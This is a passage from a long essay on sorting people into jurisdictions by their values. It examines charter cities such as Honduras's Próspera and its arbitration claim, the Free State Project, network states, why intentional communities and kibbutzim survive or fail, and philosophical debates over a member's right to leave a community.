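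Incomplete sorting can be worse for some people than none. Suppose most people in the two villages manage to organize an exchange, so that 90% of one village wants no parks and 10% still wants to spend 10. That village now spends 1 unit per person. The average loss falls from 25 to 9, but the loss for the park lovers who couldn't move rises from 25 to 81. Who is unable to move therefore matters more when a partition relies more on sorting. James Madison made a related point in 1787 when he defended the proposed American union, arguing that a majority finds it harder to impose its will on a minority in a large and varied republic than in a small one.

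Federations also show that giving regions more autonomy does not always keep them content. Some scholars credit federalism with calming ethnic conflict, while others blame it for helping to break up Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union. In a model that Spolaore describes, extra autonomy makes secession less attractive only in countries that are already highly decentralized, and a little more autonomy can make secession more attractive in a centralized country. Autonomy is also more likely to keep a country together where nobody expects to change borders by force.

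If places change people's politics, as the voter studies suggest, a partition would influence people's values as well as match them with territories. Someone who reflects on their values after thirty years in a community may reach different conclusions than they would have before moving there. A division meant to follow idealized values would therefore depend on whether people reflected before or after they moved.

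## Founding new jurisdictions: charter cities and planned migrations

Tiebout's movers choose among towns that already exist. People who like none of them can try to found a new one. They need land, the legal authority to make their own rules there, residents, and some protection against a government that later withdraws that authority.

Founders of a new jurisdiction usually have to get land and legal authority from an existing state, because states claim nearly all habitable land. In 1972 a group of libertarians piled sand onto the Minerva Reefs in the South Pacific and proclaimed a republic. Tonga annexed the reefs within months. Most founders now ask a host state for permission and offer investment and jobs in return.

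Permission can be hard to get even in a country where the idea has support. Bloomberg Law's *Libertarian City Dream in Honduras Becomes $11 Billion Nightmare* describes an earlier plan for "Prosperity Zones" that lawmakers in six US states considered. State officials were unsure whether the zones were constitutional, and city and county leaders saw them as competitors. Promoters tried to avoid the competition by choosing unpopulated places, but nobody wanted to move there. Mark Lutter, who now heads the Charter Cities Institute, doubts that even ideal laws would persuade many people to leave a fairly well-governed country for a remote area.

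### From charter cities to the ZEDE law

The economist Paul Romer began promoting charter cities in 2009. Hong Kong had grown rich under British rule while mainland China stayed poor, and Romer wanted poor countries to get similar results by choice. A host country would set aside empty land and write a charter of rules for it. People and firms would come if they liked the charter, and a trusted foreign government would guarantee that the rules lasted. Otherwise, investors would be reluctant to build a port or a power station in a city whose host could rewrite the charter the following year. Romer's first prospect was Madagascar, but its president lost power in 2009 before the plan could go ahead.

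Honduras tried next. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a history by a left-wing Spanish news site hostile to the project, recounts how Congress amended the constitution in 2011 to allow largely autonomous "special development regions". Opponents filed more than 50 legal challenges, and the Supreme Court struck the scheme down in October 2012. Two months later, Congress dismissed four of the five judges in the court's constitutional chamber, all four of whom had ruled against the scheme. Congress amended the constitution again in January 2013, and later that year it passed a law creating Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs, from the Spanish initials).

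Romer had already quit after learning that the government had signed a deal with investors without telling the commission that was supposed to oversee the project. The ZEDE law also dropped the foreign guarantor, so investors would have to rely on treaties and contracts for protection. It gave supervision to a Committee for the Adoption of Best Practices. According to Tercera Información, the committee's members were loyal to Juan Orlando Hernández, who led Congress in 2012 and then became president.

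### Próspera's rules and residents

The first zone was Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán. The company behind it bought its land, which Criterio.hn's *ZEDE Próspera* puts at more than 2.5 million square metres, or 3.1% of the island. A purchase requires the seller's consent but not the neighbours'. According to FPIF's *Crypto Bros Are Trying to Bankrupt Honduras for Scuttling Their Private Cities*, people in the nearby village of Crawfish Rock thought the project was a tourist development until mid-2020, when they learned that the ZEDE law also allowed expropriation. The president of the village council says nobody consulted them. The company maintains that neighbouring communities supported it in 2018 and 2019.

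Brimen, the founder of Próspera, describes its rules in *Honduras Próspera*. People pay an effective income tax of 5% and companies pay an effective 1%, along with a small sales tax and a 1% tax on land value. A firm in a regulated industry can follow Honduran law, the law of any of about thirty other countries, or a rule Próspera writes for it. Private arbitrators settle disputes and must decide many cases within sixty days, compared with a Honduran average of about twenty months.

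Residents have limited political power. New rules need approval from two-thirds of a nine-member council of trustees, or six votes. Residents will eventually elect five trustees and the company's side appoints the other four, so the elected trustees will need at least one appointee's vote to pass a rule. Brimen defends the appointed seats as a way to protect long-term decisions from short-term politics. Residents can nominate Próspera's chief official once there are 1,000 of them, and can repeal any rule by direct vote once there are 10,000.

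Próspera reported 2,399 residents in March 2026, but only 255 of them lived there. The others were e-residents, who sign up to its legal system without moving. If the thresholds count only people who live in the zone, there are still far too few residents to repeal anything. The zone is also far smaller than its founders hoped. Paya Magazine's *Roatan's Beauty, Truth & Wisdom* (2023) records a target of at least $500 million in foreign investment and 10,000 direct jobs by 2025. Workers can commute, so 10,000 jobs wouldn't require 10,000 residents, but the zone's population is closer to a village's than a city's, and its school has 53 pupils.

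### Repeal and the claim against Honduras

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in 2021 after promising to abolish the ZEDEs, and Congress repealed the ZEDE law in April 2022. Congress also began removing the zones from the constitution but never finished. In September 2024, the Supreme Court declared the law void from the beginning, as if Congress had never passed it. *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE* (Sarmiento, 2026) explains that a majority of the judges held that the zones violated parts of the constitution that nobody may amend, including those on territory and the justice system.

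Honduras Próspera's *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025), the company's main legal filing, objects that the same court upheld the zones in 2014 and that Castro's government later "stacked" it. Opponents of the zones make a similar complaint about the 2012 dismissals. In both cases the court ruled differently after Congress had changed the judges, so an investor who relied on the 2014 ruling was relying on a political majority.

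The company had meanwhile taken Honduras to arbitration under a trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. It sought up to $10.775 billion, about a third of Honduras's annual economic output. It argues that Honduras promised 50 years of legal stability, partly through a contract signed in March 2021. It also argues that the trade agreement entitles it to treatment as good as Honduras gives investors from other countries, and that Honduras promised Kuwaiti investors 50 years of stability in a treaty with Kuwait.

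Honduras replies that Próspera behaves like a sovereign state. In a filing on italaw, a database of investment disputes, Honduras complains that the company claims the power to enact practically all the law in its territory. Honduras also argues that the company never set up the zone as the ZEDE law requires.

The tribunal has not decided who is right, but it has ruled against Honduras on early procedural questions. Simson (2025), in *Honduras Loses Bid To Duck US Developer's $11B Claim*, reports that it rejected Honduras's argument that the case should be dismissed because the company had not gone to Honduran courts first. In April 2026 it also refused to hear Honduras's objections separately from the main dispute. The company now wants $1.63 billion, about 85% less than before, and says it would much prefer talks, according to Mealey's *Island City Investors Want Honduras To 'See Reason'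 Or Pay $1.63 Billion* (2026).

A friendlier government took office in January 2026 under Nasry Asfura, whose National Party had created the zones. Castro had withdrawn Honduras from the World Bank's arbitration centre, ICSID, in 2024. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) reports that Asfura brought the country back in March to attract investment. He has not restored the ZEDEs. In September, Cruz's *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (2026) still described them as legally void.

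That month Próspera swore in a "civil prosecutor". *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera* (Quintero, 2026) reports that the state's attorney responded with a criminal complaint accusing two people of treason and usurping public functions. Próspera proposed talks the next day. The arbitrators planned to visit Roatán in October to inspect the investments. So Próspera was still operating in late 2026 under a law that the country's highest court had declared void from the start.

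### Can a host state bind its successors?

Brimen lists three safeguards for Próspera. Congress needs a two-thirds vote to make any important change to the ZEDE law, treaties oblige Honduras to keep its promises to investors, and the company can enforce its charter through arbitration. The first failed once the zones became unpopular enough for two-thirds of Congress to vote for repeal. The other two survived the repeal, and Honduras's withdrawal from ICSID did not stop the company's arbitration case. But other ICSID members only have to enforce the part of an award that orders a payment. If the company wins, it may receive a great deal of money, but nobody can force Honduras to give it back the power to write laws.

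Arbitration therefore puts a price on breaking the promise. A later government can break it anyway if the price is low. A very high price may deter that government but may also ruin the country. A critic in Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation* warns that paying the original claim would "break a state". The company's lawyer answers that Honduras can avoid paying anything by honouring its 50-year promise.

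That answer would be more persuasive if the people who made the promise had been entitled to make it. Few people think a new president may ignore debts left by earlier governments, but a debt does not transfer the power to make laws. The company signed its contract in 2021, the last year of a government that voters were about to reject. A Honduran born when it was signed would be 50 before voters could change the arrangement without paying for it.

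A foreign guarantor might not be able to protect a new jurisdiction from its host. In 1984 China promised Britain by treaty that Hong Kong would keep its own system for 50 years after 1997. In 2020, less than halfway through that period, Beijing imposed a national security law on the city. Britain called this a clear breach but could not reverse it. Hong Kong still has its own currency and low taxes, which are useful to China. A host can apparently keep a promise for decades while it benefits, but founders who want to live by values the host dislikes need protection for the parts of the promise that it would rather take back.

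### Moving to a state that already exists

In 2001 Jason Sorens, a graduate student in political science, proposed that 20,000 libertarians move to one small American state and influence its politics. His plan, the Free State Project, needed no new land or legal powers. Those who signed up chose New Hampshire, which already had no general income or sales tax. Its House of Representatives has 400 members, about one for every 3,500 people, so a small group can win seats.

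The pledge was an assurance contract, in which people promised to move within five years once 20,000 had signed. Waiting for enough signatures addresses the problem of the two villages, where nobody gains by moving alone. The project reached 20,000 signatures in February 2016, but nobody could enforce the promises. By the project's own count, about 6,200 people had moved by May 2022, fewer than a third of the number who had pledged and less than half a percent of the state's population.

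The Free Staters who moved to New Hampshire have had a lot of influence for such a small group. By 2021 one of them, Jason Osborne, led the Republican majority in the state House. The state has since created publicly funded accounts that pay for private schooling and abolished its tax on interest and dividends. Both changes also needed the votes of many Republicans who never joined the Free State Project, so it is hard to tell how much difference the newcomers made. In 2022 a Free Stater proposed a vote on leaving the United States, and the House rejected the idea by 323 to 13.

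Planned migration also changes the rules for existing residents, a drawback that founding a colony on an empty island does not have. In March 2022 a Free Stater in the small town of Croydon proposed cutting the school budget from $1.7 million to $800,000, and voters at a thinly attended town meeting approved the cut 20 to 14. Other residents then forced a second meeting, where voters reversed it 377 to 2.

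### Network states and pop-up cities

In *The Network State* (2022), the investor Balaji Srinivasan proposes starting with the people and finding the land later. An online community would form around a shared moral principle, buy property in scattered places and eventually win diplomatic recognition. Of all these designs, this one relies most openly on sorting people by their values. No project has come close to winning diplomatic recognition. Srinivasan's own Network School, which opened in a Malaysian hotel in 2024, lets people choose their neighbours, but they live under Malaysian law.

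Pop-up cities are a more modest version, in which a few hundred people live together for a month or two to see whether they like it. One of them, Vitalia, brought people who want to live much longer to Próspera in early 2024, and a permanent project called Infinita City grew out of it. Próspera's *e-Gov Portal* credits Infinita with more than 150 startups in incubation and more than $20 million raised for them. These figures measure business activity and are weak evidence of whether a community has formed. Network School's *Próspera* ranks the zone that hosts Infinita among the most advanced projects of its kind, which suggests that most of the others are even smaller.

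### What people came for

Próspera advertises quick registration, a few low taxes and a choice of regulations. Some visitors come for one specific freedom. Air Mail reports that Bryan Johnson, a rich American trying to reverse his own ageing, travelled to Roatán twice for a gene therapy that American regulators have not approved. The investors may have different motives. In Crowell's *A Crypto Libertarian Paradise Just Lost An Existential Battle With Honduras*, Thibault Serlet, a researcher at a consultancy on special economic zones, says that most of them are libertarians who want similar experiments in their own countries. He thinks the development might make more money as an ordinary hotel project.

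Values are hard to separate from self-interest here, because a libertarian who moves for lower taxes is acting on both. The best evidence would come from people for whom the two conflict, such as investors who stayed in Próspera after it became a bad investment. Próspera's resident count more than doubled in the year to March 2026, well after the Supreme Court's ruling. But about nine in ten residents are e-residents, who have much less to lose than someone who has bought a house there.

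The Free State Project is better evidence that some people will move for political ideals, since New Hampshire taxes newcomers the same as existing residents. But most people who pledged to move there didn't, and people who sign such a pledge are probably more willing to move than almost anyone else.

All these projects also drew on much the same group of people, mostly libertarians and technology entrepreneurs, so they are weak evidence of whether socialists, conservative Christians or environmentalists would sort themselves in the same way. The group may be this narrow partly because host states give special powers to projects that promise investment. Daniel would have trouble persuading Honduras to give him part of an island to leave undeveloped.

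## Survival and failure of intentional communities

Founders who find land and settlers still have to keep the community going. People have been trying to do this for centuries in intentional communities, such as communes, religious colonies and the Israeli kibbutzim, where members choose to live together to share a way of life. These communities all had to obey a state's laws but ran much of their daily life by their own values.

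### Why communities fall apart

A community that shares its income gives its members little financial reason to work. If 100 members share equally, a member who produces 100 units more or less changes their own income by only one unit.

Equal sharing gives the most productive members a reason to leave, since they could earn more elsewhere, and attracts people who would earn less elsewhere. Each productive member who leaves reduces the share that each remaining member receives, so the next most productive has more reason to follow.

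Other problems arise even when members keep their own incomes. A founder may hold a group together by personal authority that nobody can inherit. Oneida, a religious commune in New York State, lasted 33 years. Its founder, John Humphrey Noyes, tried to pass control to a son who did not share his faith, but failed, and in 1881 the members turned the commune into a company. Communities that borrow too much can lose their land, and every community must replace members who leave or die.

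For *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (2006), the sociologists Bader, Mencken and Parker wrote to American communes that had disappeared from a national directory. One had closed because somebody sold the land. Another blamed "too much transient energy", bad leadership and having no procedure for resolving conflicts. A third had dissolved after some of its key members left because of family demands.

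### Two communities in one town

The Harmony Society, a German Protestant sect led by George Rapp, began building the town of New Harmony, Indiana, in 1814. Its members gave their property to the group, practised celibacy and expected Christ to return soon. In 1825 they sold the town to Robert Owen, a rich Welsh-born mill owner, who started his own community there to show that people would become cooperative and rational in the right surroundings.

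Owen invited almost anyone who was willing to work. Hundreds of people arrived within weeks, but too few of them had the skills to run the workshops the Harmonists had left behind. Owen covered the losses and spent much of the first year away. In early 1826 the residents adopted common property and equality, then quarrelled over who was doing the work and how to govern the town. They wrote one constitution after another and split into smaller groups. By the middle of 1827 the experiment was over and Owen had lost most of his fortune.

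The Harmonists built a new town in Pennsylvania, and their society survived until 1905. The land and buildings at New Harmony therefore cannot explain why Owen's community failed so quickly. But the two groups differed in many other ways. Rapp's followers already knew one another and had given up their savings to join, while Owen's settlers were mostly strangers living partly at his expense. This comparison alone cannot show how much religion mattered.

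### Kanter's theory of commitment

In *Commitment and Community* (1972), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter looked for such differences across a larger group of 30 American communities of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. She classed the nine that lasted at least 25 years as successful and the other 21 as unsuccessful.

Kanter had set out the theory in an earlier article, *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968). It distinguishes three kinds of commitment, each of which a community can build in two ways:

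| Commitment | How a community builds it |
|---|---|
| To staying | Members give up pleasures or comforts, and invest property or labour they would lose by leaving |
| To one another | Members loosen their outside ties, and share work, meals and rituals |
| To the rules | Members humble themselves, for instance through confession, and submit to a higher authority |

The communities that lasted generally used more of these practices than the others did. But a community that survives for 50 years has more time to adopt them and leaves better records. All nine of the successful communities were religious, as Bader and colleagues point out, although Kanter played down the importance of religion. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of confession or shared property from the effect of the beliefs behind them.

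The Shakers used nearly every practice on Kanter's list. Their founder, Ann Lee, brought a handful of followers from England to America in 1774. Shakers confessed their sins, gave up private property and sex, and treated work as worship. Men and women lived in the same large houses but kept apart. Lee died in 1784, before most Shaker villages existed, and her successors replaced her personal authority with written covenants and a hierarchy in which men and women held parallel offices.

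By the middle of the nineteenth century there were several thousand Shakers in about 20 villages. Celibacy strengthened members' loyalty to the group, but it also meant that they had no children and depended on converts and on orphans they took in, many of whom left when they grew up. As factory jobs and public orphanages spread, fewer people came. By the 2020s only two or three Shakers remained, all in one village in Maine. The sociologist T. P. Schwartz, who studied the Shakers and Oneida, found a conflict between what made such communities equal and what helped them last.

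### Do religious communities last longer?

Three later studies compared many more communities, and in all three, religious communes survived better than secular ones. Stephan and Stephan (1973) examined 143 American communes active between 1776 and 1900, and the anthropologist Richard Sosis (2000) examined 200 from the nineteenth century. Bader and colleagues followed 454 modern communes from 1995 to 2000.

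| Study | Period of survival | Religious | Secular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephan and Stephan | 10 years | 63% | 17% |
| Sosis | 20 years | 39% | 6% |
| Bader and colleagues | 5 years | 86% | 78% |

One explanation is that religious groups ask more of their members. Suppose a commune is worth 30 units to someone who believes in it and 10 to someone who only wants free meals. If everyone who joins must give up alcohol and attend dawn prayers, and the total burden on each person is 15 units, only the believer will join. *Why Aren't We All Hutterites?* (Sosis, 2003) develops this idea that rituals are hard-to-fake signs of commitment. The Hutterites are a Christian group whose members have held property in common for most of the time since the sixteenth century.

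Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, studied 83 nineteenth-century American communes. They counted each commune's taboos and required rituals, such as limits on food, sex, possessions and contact with outsiders. Religious communes imposed more than twice as many as secular ones. Religious communes that imposed more of them lasted longer, but there was no such relationship among secular communes.

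Sosis suggests that rules that require sacrifice work better when members consider them sacred. If a secular commune bans meat for health reasons, members can check whether they feel healthier and argue for repeal if they don't. A member who believes that God forbids meat can't test the rule this way. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge offer a related explanation, that religious members expect their main reward after death, whereas members of a secular commune expect a better life now and can see whether they are getting one.

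The difference could also be partly statistical. Secular communes imposed fewer requirements and mostly failed quickly, so there was less variation from which to detect a relationship between requirements and survival. A correlation also does not show that strict rules caused religious communes to survive, since perhaps only an already devoted group can impose them.

Bader and colleagues controlled for more differences between communes than most earlier researchers had. After they accounted for size, age, land ownership and several other characteristics, religious communes no longer had a statistically significant survival advantage. Communes that owned their land had about two and a half times the odds of surviving. Each extra year of age raised the odds by 8%, and the estimates imply that doubling the membership raised them by about 39%. The researchers reported a far larger effect for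 size because they misread a logarithmic coefficient. Income sharing and joining fees, two of the costs that might deter free-riders, made no clear difference to survival.

The article concludes that religion has no simple, direct effect on survival, but the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Missing data reduced the sample for this analysis to 233 communes. Religious communes had an estimated 48% better odds of surviving, though with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. They were also about three and a half years older on average, and if religion had helped them reach that age, controlling for age would hide part of its effect. The directory also left out traditional monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are among the most demanding religious communities in the country.

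### The communities nobody counted

Survival figures also depend on which communities researchers can find. A commune that breaks up after three months rarely gets into a directory or a history book, so all these studies probably understate early failure. Of the 454 communes that Bader and colleagues could trace, 19% had closed within five years. They could not trace another 96, and if all of those had also closed within five years, the figure would be 33%.

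Communes may also appear to become safer with age partly because the fragile ones close first. Suppose 50 fragile communes each have a 20% chance of closing in any year and 50 sturdy ones each have a 2% chance. In the first year, about 11% of all the communes close. After ten years, about 41 sturdy communes and 5 fragile ones remain, and only about 4% close each year, although no commune has become any safer.

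Founders who copy a famous long-lived community don't know how many forgotten communities had the same habits and failed. Kanter's comparison is valuable, despite its small size, because it includes failed communities.

### Equality in the kibbutz

Hardly any kibbutzim have closed, so researchers can study what they had to change to survive. Young Jewish immigrants, many of them socialists from eastern Europe, founded the first in 1910, and most of the others date from the 1930s and 1940s. Members owned everything in common, ate together and received equal shares of the income whatever work they did. By 1995 there were 268 kibbutzim with about 120,000 members.

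*The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2007) argues that equal sharing on kibbutzim was a form of insurance as well as an ideal. The founders were young, had similar prospects and did not know who would fall ill or turn out to be a good farmer. In the early days, malaria could keep half the workforce in bed. People in that position have good reason to share whatever they produce. Equal sharing is harder to sustain later, when they know who is productive and anyone may leave.

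Common property can keep productive members from leaving a kibbutz that shares income equally. Suppose half the members could earn 100 outside the kibbutz and half could earn 60, and that they produce the same amounts inside it. Equal sharing gives everyone 80, so the productive half will leave. Now suppose the kibbutz also owns a factory that earns 20 per member, and that people who leave lose their claim to it. Everyone then receives 100, and the productive members have no financial reason to leave.

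If the factory's earnings fall to 10 per member, an equal share is only 90. The kibbutz must pay its productive members 100 to keep them, which leaves 80 for the others. That is still more than the 60 they could earn outside, but members no longer receive equal shares.

The kibbutzim had other ways to make leaving harder. Members could not save money or inherit it from their parents, and for many years the kibbutzim discouraged education that would be useful elsewhere. They also screened applicants, who had to live on a kibbutz for a year or two before its members voted on admitting them.

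Social pressure discouraged laziness. A veteran of the first kibbutz remembered a man who shirked his work. Nobody said anything to him, but the atmosphere at dinner was so bad that he left the next morning. Censuses between 1961 and 1995 found that kibbutz members worked longer hours than other Israeli Jews, but hours are easier to observe than effort. In a 2005 survey, members of more equal kibbutzim rated their communities' work ethic lower than members of less equal ones did, but rated their social atmosphere higher.

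Productive people were still more likely to leave. Abramitzky matched individual records from the 1983 and 1995 censuses and found that more than a fifth of kibbutz members had left between the two. Those with more education and more skilled jobs left at higher rates, and the difference was larger than among people who moved to cities from other rural areas. People who joined a kibbutz had been earning about 20% less than those who didn't. Braude (2019), in a review of Abramitzky's later book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, warns against generalizing from these twelve years to a century of history.

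### The debt crisis

The kibbutzim faced their worst crisis yet in those years. They had borrowed heavily to build houses and factories when inflation was high and loans were cheap. In 1985 the Israeli government brought inflation down with a programme that included very high interest rates, and many kibbutzim could not repay their debts. By the 1990s they owed a total of $6 billion, according to The Forward's *The Kibbutz at 100*.

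The crisis hit some kibbutzim much harder than others, and new regulations stopped them from borrowing from one another. Abramitzky could therefore compare communities with similar rules whose wealth had suddenly diverged. Those that stayed richer lost fewer members and kept more of their equality. Kibbutzim in the more socialist of the two main federations were almost 20 percentage points more likely to keep equal sharing than those in the other. But wealth explained more of the variation in equality than ideology did, and ideology did not predict how many people left.

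This is better evidence than the commune studies, because the change in wealth came largely from outside the kibbutzim. The change was not completely random, though, since badly managed kibbutzim may have borrowed more and might have lost members anyway. Ideology is also harder to measure than wealth, so its effect would tend to look smaller than it is. Braude notes other pressures in the same period, including weaker political support and better opportunities outside. A technology boom in the 1990s made leaving especially attractive to skilled members.

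By 2004 only about 15% of kibbutzim still shared all income equally. Most of the others let members keep part of what they earned and used the rest to fund a safety net. Braude concludes from Abramitzky's book that insurance may have mattered more to members than equality, since insurance outlasted equality in most kibbutzim.

Twenty years later, there are still few communal kibbutzim. In *Communal and Mixed Kibbutzim*, a survey by the University of Haifa's kibbutz research institute, Getz and Goldemberg (2025) counted 34 at the end of 2024, or 13% of all kibbutzim, including some that combine communal and individual income. Two of the 34 had decided to give up the communal model, and eight more were discussing changes to their way of life.

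The kibbutzim as a whole are doing well, however. Padova's *Share of Kibbutzim with Over 100 Million Shekels in Equity Nearly Doubled* (2026) reports a rise from 20% in 2009 to 39% in 2024. The kibbutz population has nearly doubled since 2005, and most kibbutzim have long waiting lists. Walla's *The Sword and the Sickle, 2026 Version* (2026) reports that the movement has decided to resume founding kibbutzim after 40 years without a new one.

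These numbers don't show that more people want to live by the founders' values, since a family on a waiting list may care more about a house in the country and good neighbours than about socialism. The sociologist Palgi explains in *Kibbutz* that every permanent resident of the classic kibbutz had to be a full member with equal rights and duties, but many residents today are not members. The Jerusalem Post notes that most kibbutzim have privatized at least some of their salaries, housing or businesses.

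### Is survival the same as success?

The kibbutz has lasted more than a century as an institution, but most kibbutzim have given up the equality that made them distinctive. Whether the kibbutz has survived therefore depends on whether survival includes keeping that equality. By contrast, the few remaining Shakers have kept their faith, but their movement has almost died out.

The Foundation for Intentional Community's *The Value of Community* (2017) questions Kanter's use of 25 years as the test of success. Long-lived communities can teach others how to keep members and outlive a founder, but short-lived ones may give their members what they came for or influence people elsewhere. New Harmony failed as a commune within about two years, yet some of the scientists and teachers Owen attracted stayed, and the town became a centre of American geology.

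As with Nozick's filter, a community can also survive because its members find it hard to leave. A commune that keeps the property of departing members will probably outlast an equally pleasant one that returns it.

Frequent failure matters less if people can easily join another community. If communes kept closing at the five-year rate that Bader and colleagues found among those whose fate they knew, half would close within about 17 years. A partition therefore needs rules for what happens to a territory when its community dissolves. But a purpose like Daniel's requires permanence. If his fellow nature lovers kept a star wild for a thousand years and then disbanded, the next owner could still use it for fuel.

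## The right to leave

The right of exit is a member's right to leave a community, together with whatever makes leaving possible in practice. Partition schemes let communities impose rules that few people would accept from a state, on the grounds that members can go elsewhere. The right of exit therefore has to make membership voluntary and give rulers a reason to treat people decently. If a community keeps the property of people who leave, nobody can tell whether the others stay because they like it.

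David Hume's *Of the Original Contract* (1748) rejects the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its country. Hume argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice about leaving. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who does not consent to the captain's authority just because he doesn't jump into the sea.

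The right to leave can restrain rulers only if they lose something when people go. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, Alexander predicts that factory owners whose workers keep leaving for a communally owned factory nearby will eventually let the remaining workers unionize. That is plausible as long as the owners need workers. In the world of *AI 2040*, where few people have jobs, a ruler whose machines did all the work might be glad to see discontented members leave.

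### Exit and voice

Members who dislike how a community is run can also stay and complain. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice", and argued that easy exit can weaken voice. He had noticed that Nigeria's state railway remained inefficient despite competition from lorries. He reasoned that the customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railway had lost the people most likely to complain. Losing their business put little pressure on the railway to improve, because the government covered its losses.

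The same thing can happen in a community that votes. Suppose 60 of its 100 voters want reform. If the 25 reformers who care most move away, only 35 of the remaining 75 want it, and they lose votes that the 60 would have won. The 25 may be happier in their new home, but the other 35 are worse off. This is a problem for Nozick's filter, because a bad community might survive for a long time, run by the people who made it bad.

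Rulers sometimes use exit to weaken opposition. East Germany expelled dissidents to West Germany and let the West German government buy political prisoners' freedom, which deprived the opposition of many of its leaders. But Hirschman concluded in a 1993 article that exit and voice had worked together in 1989. Tens of thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary that year, and their departure encouraged others to demonstrate, some of them chanting that they were staying. A community may also listen more carefully to a critic it doesn't want to lose. So whether exit weakens voice depends partly on who leaves and how much the rulers mind losing them.

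### What must a community do for people who want to leave?

Kukathas considers the freedom to leave the individual's only fundamental right, which holds whether or not the community recognizes it. A community may not keep anyone by force, but it doesn't have to prepare members for life outside or make leaving easy. Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, quotes his view that people's preferences have "no bearing on whether or not" they are free, which depends on whether they may act on those preferences. Kukathas likewise thinks that what a person would lose by leaving affects the decision to leave, not the freedom to make it. A large loss is also not always a sign of oppression, since someone with close friends and a beautiful home loses more by moving than someone with neither.

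The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin thought many women had this freedom in law but not in practice. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny*, Okin (2002) argues that some groups give girls less schooling than boys, marry them off young and teach them to depend on men. As adults, these women have the same legal right to leave as their brothers but much less chance of using it. They also have less influence at home, because nobody takes a woman's threat to leave seriously if she could not support herself. Okin also objects to making a woman choose between accepting mistreatment and losing her family and her faith.

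Fagan supports Okin's side with research by Sawitri Saharso on abused wives in Hindu communities in the Netherlands. Dutch law let these women divorce like anyone else, but many had grown up believing that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally. Their community did not accept divorce or remarriage, and their parents would often not take them back because of the disgrace. Fagan argues that for some of them, leaving would have meant becoming a different person.

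One woman Fagan quotes compares her culture to the blood in her veins, but she also calls the honour she was taught to uphold false, so she had clearly questioned her upbringing. Her testimony is therefore better evidence that leaving can mean losing too much than that an upbringing can make leaving unthinkable. Still, women who cannot imagine leaving are unlikely to tell a researcher so, and Fagan warns against assuming that everyone who stays is satisfied.

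Kukathas's best reply is that intervention may do more harm than the problem it is meant to fix. A state that can remake communities so that everyone can leave them can also remake them for bad reasons, and a state is harder to escape than a village. Australian officials took Aboriginal children from their families for much of the twentieth century, often claiming to act for the children's good. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh raises a related worry in *Varied Moral World*, a response to an earlier essay by Okin. He calls it impractical, dangerous and counterproductive to withhold rights from minority groups until they treat women equally, since beyond a certain point nobody can measure how equal the sexes are. He also shows how outsiders misread minority customs, describing Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure their parents that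 school would not corrupt them, while French feminists saw only submission.

These replies are stronger objections to remaking a community than to giving women schooling, money or a refuge. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (Zucker, 2022) argues that theorists who choose between exit and state intervention have overlooked the state's part in making women vulnerable. For instance, if a wife will lose her residence permit when she divorces, the government can help her by changing that rule without changing the community's rules.

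The political theorist Brian Barry took a position between Kukathas and Okin in *Culture and Equality* (2001). Some costs of leaving are unavoidable, as when a former Catholic can no longer receive the sacraments. Others come from people exercising their own freedom, as when old friends no longer want the leaver's company. Barry thought a group may impose both kinds, but not costs such as the loss of a job or a livelihood. He argued that the state should prevent such losses or make the group bear some of the cost.

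These costs can be hard to tell apart. The Reformed Mennonite Church expelled Robert Bear, a Pennsylvania farmer, and ordered its members to shun him. He said the shunning had wrecked his business and his family, and in 1975 the state's supreme court allowed him to sue. Each church member was free to buy potatoes from somebody else, but if nearly all of a farmer's customers belong to one church, they can ruin him just by using that freedom together. Barry's rule would also be expensive for a poor community that lost many members at once. Alexander's tax on some departing parents would charge the leaver instead.

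### Does a person's share leave too?

In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide what a community owes its former members. The Interlake Colony, a Hutterite farming community in Manitoba, had expelled several men who had joined another church, the Radio Church of God. The men asked the court to divide the colony's property and give them a share. But they had signed articles under which the colony owned everything and former members had no claim to any of it.

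The men lost because the majority held that farming was part of the Hutterites' religious life, so people outside the church had no right to a part of the farm. Justice Pigeon dissented. He thought the colony was running a farming business, and that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion. In his view, the colony's rules made this nearly impossible for people born there. The Federal Court of Appeal took a similar view of Hutterite property to the majority's in a tax case, *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975). It decided that members owed income tax on the subsistence they received, but not on a proportional share of their colony's profits.

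A colony must follow a fair procedure before expelling members, even though they may have no claim to its property once they leave. Lakeside, another Manitoba colony, expelled Daniel Hofer and several relatives after a dispute over an invention. They refused to leave, and Christianity Today's *Hutterites Use Courts against Dissident* (1990) describes how the pacifist church took the unprecedented step of asking a secular court to enforce the expulsion. The colony won at first, but in 1992 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Hofer because the colony had not given him proper notice and a chance to respond. The right to a fair hearing protects members from hasty expulsion but does not give them anything to live on afterwards.

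In a partition, someone who leaves a community might have a better claim than the Interlake men did. The Hutterites built their farm by working together, but no community makes its stars, and each member may have brought in an equal share. But a common project becomes fragile if anyone can take their share out of it. Suppose Daniel and 99 friends pool 200 stars and agree to keep them wild. A friend who changes their mind could withdraw two and sell them to Ruth. The group could avoid this by giving leavers two stars elsewhere, but only if it had set some aside.

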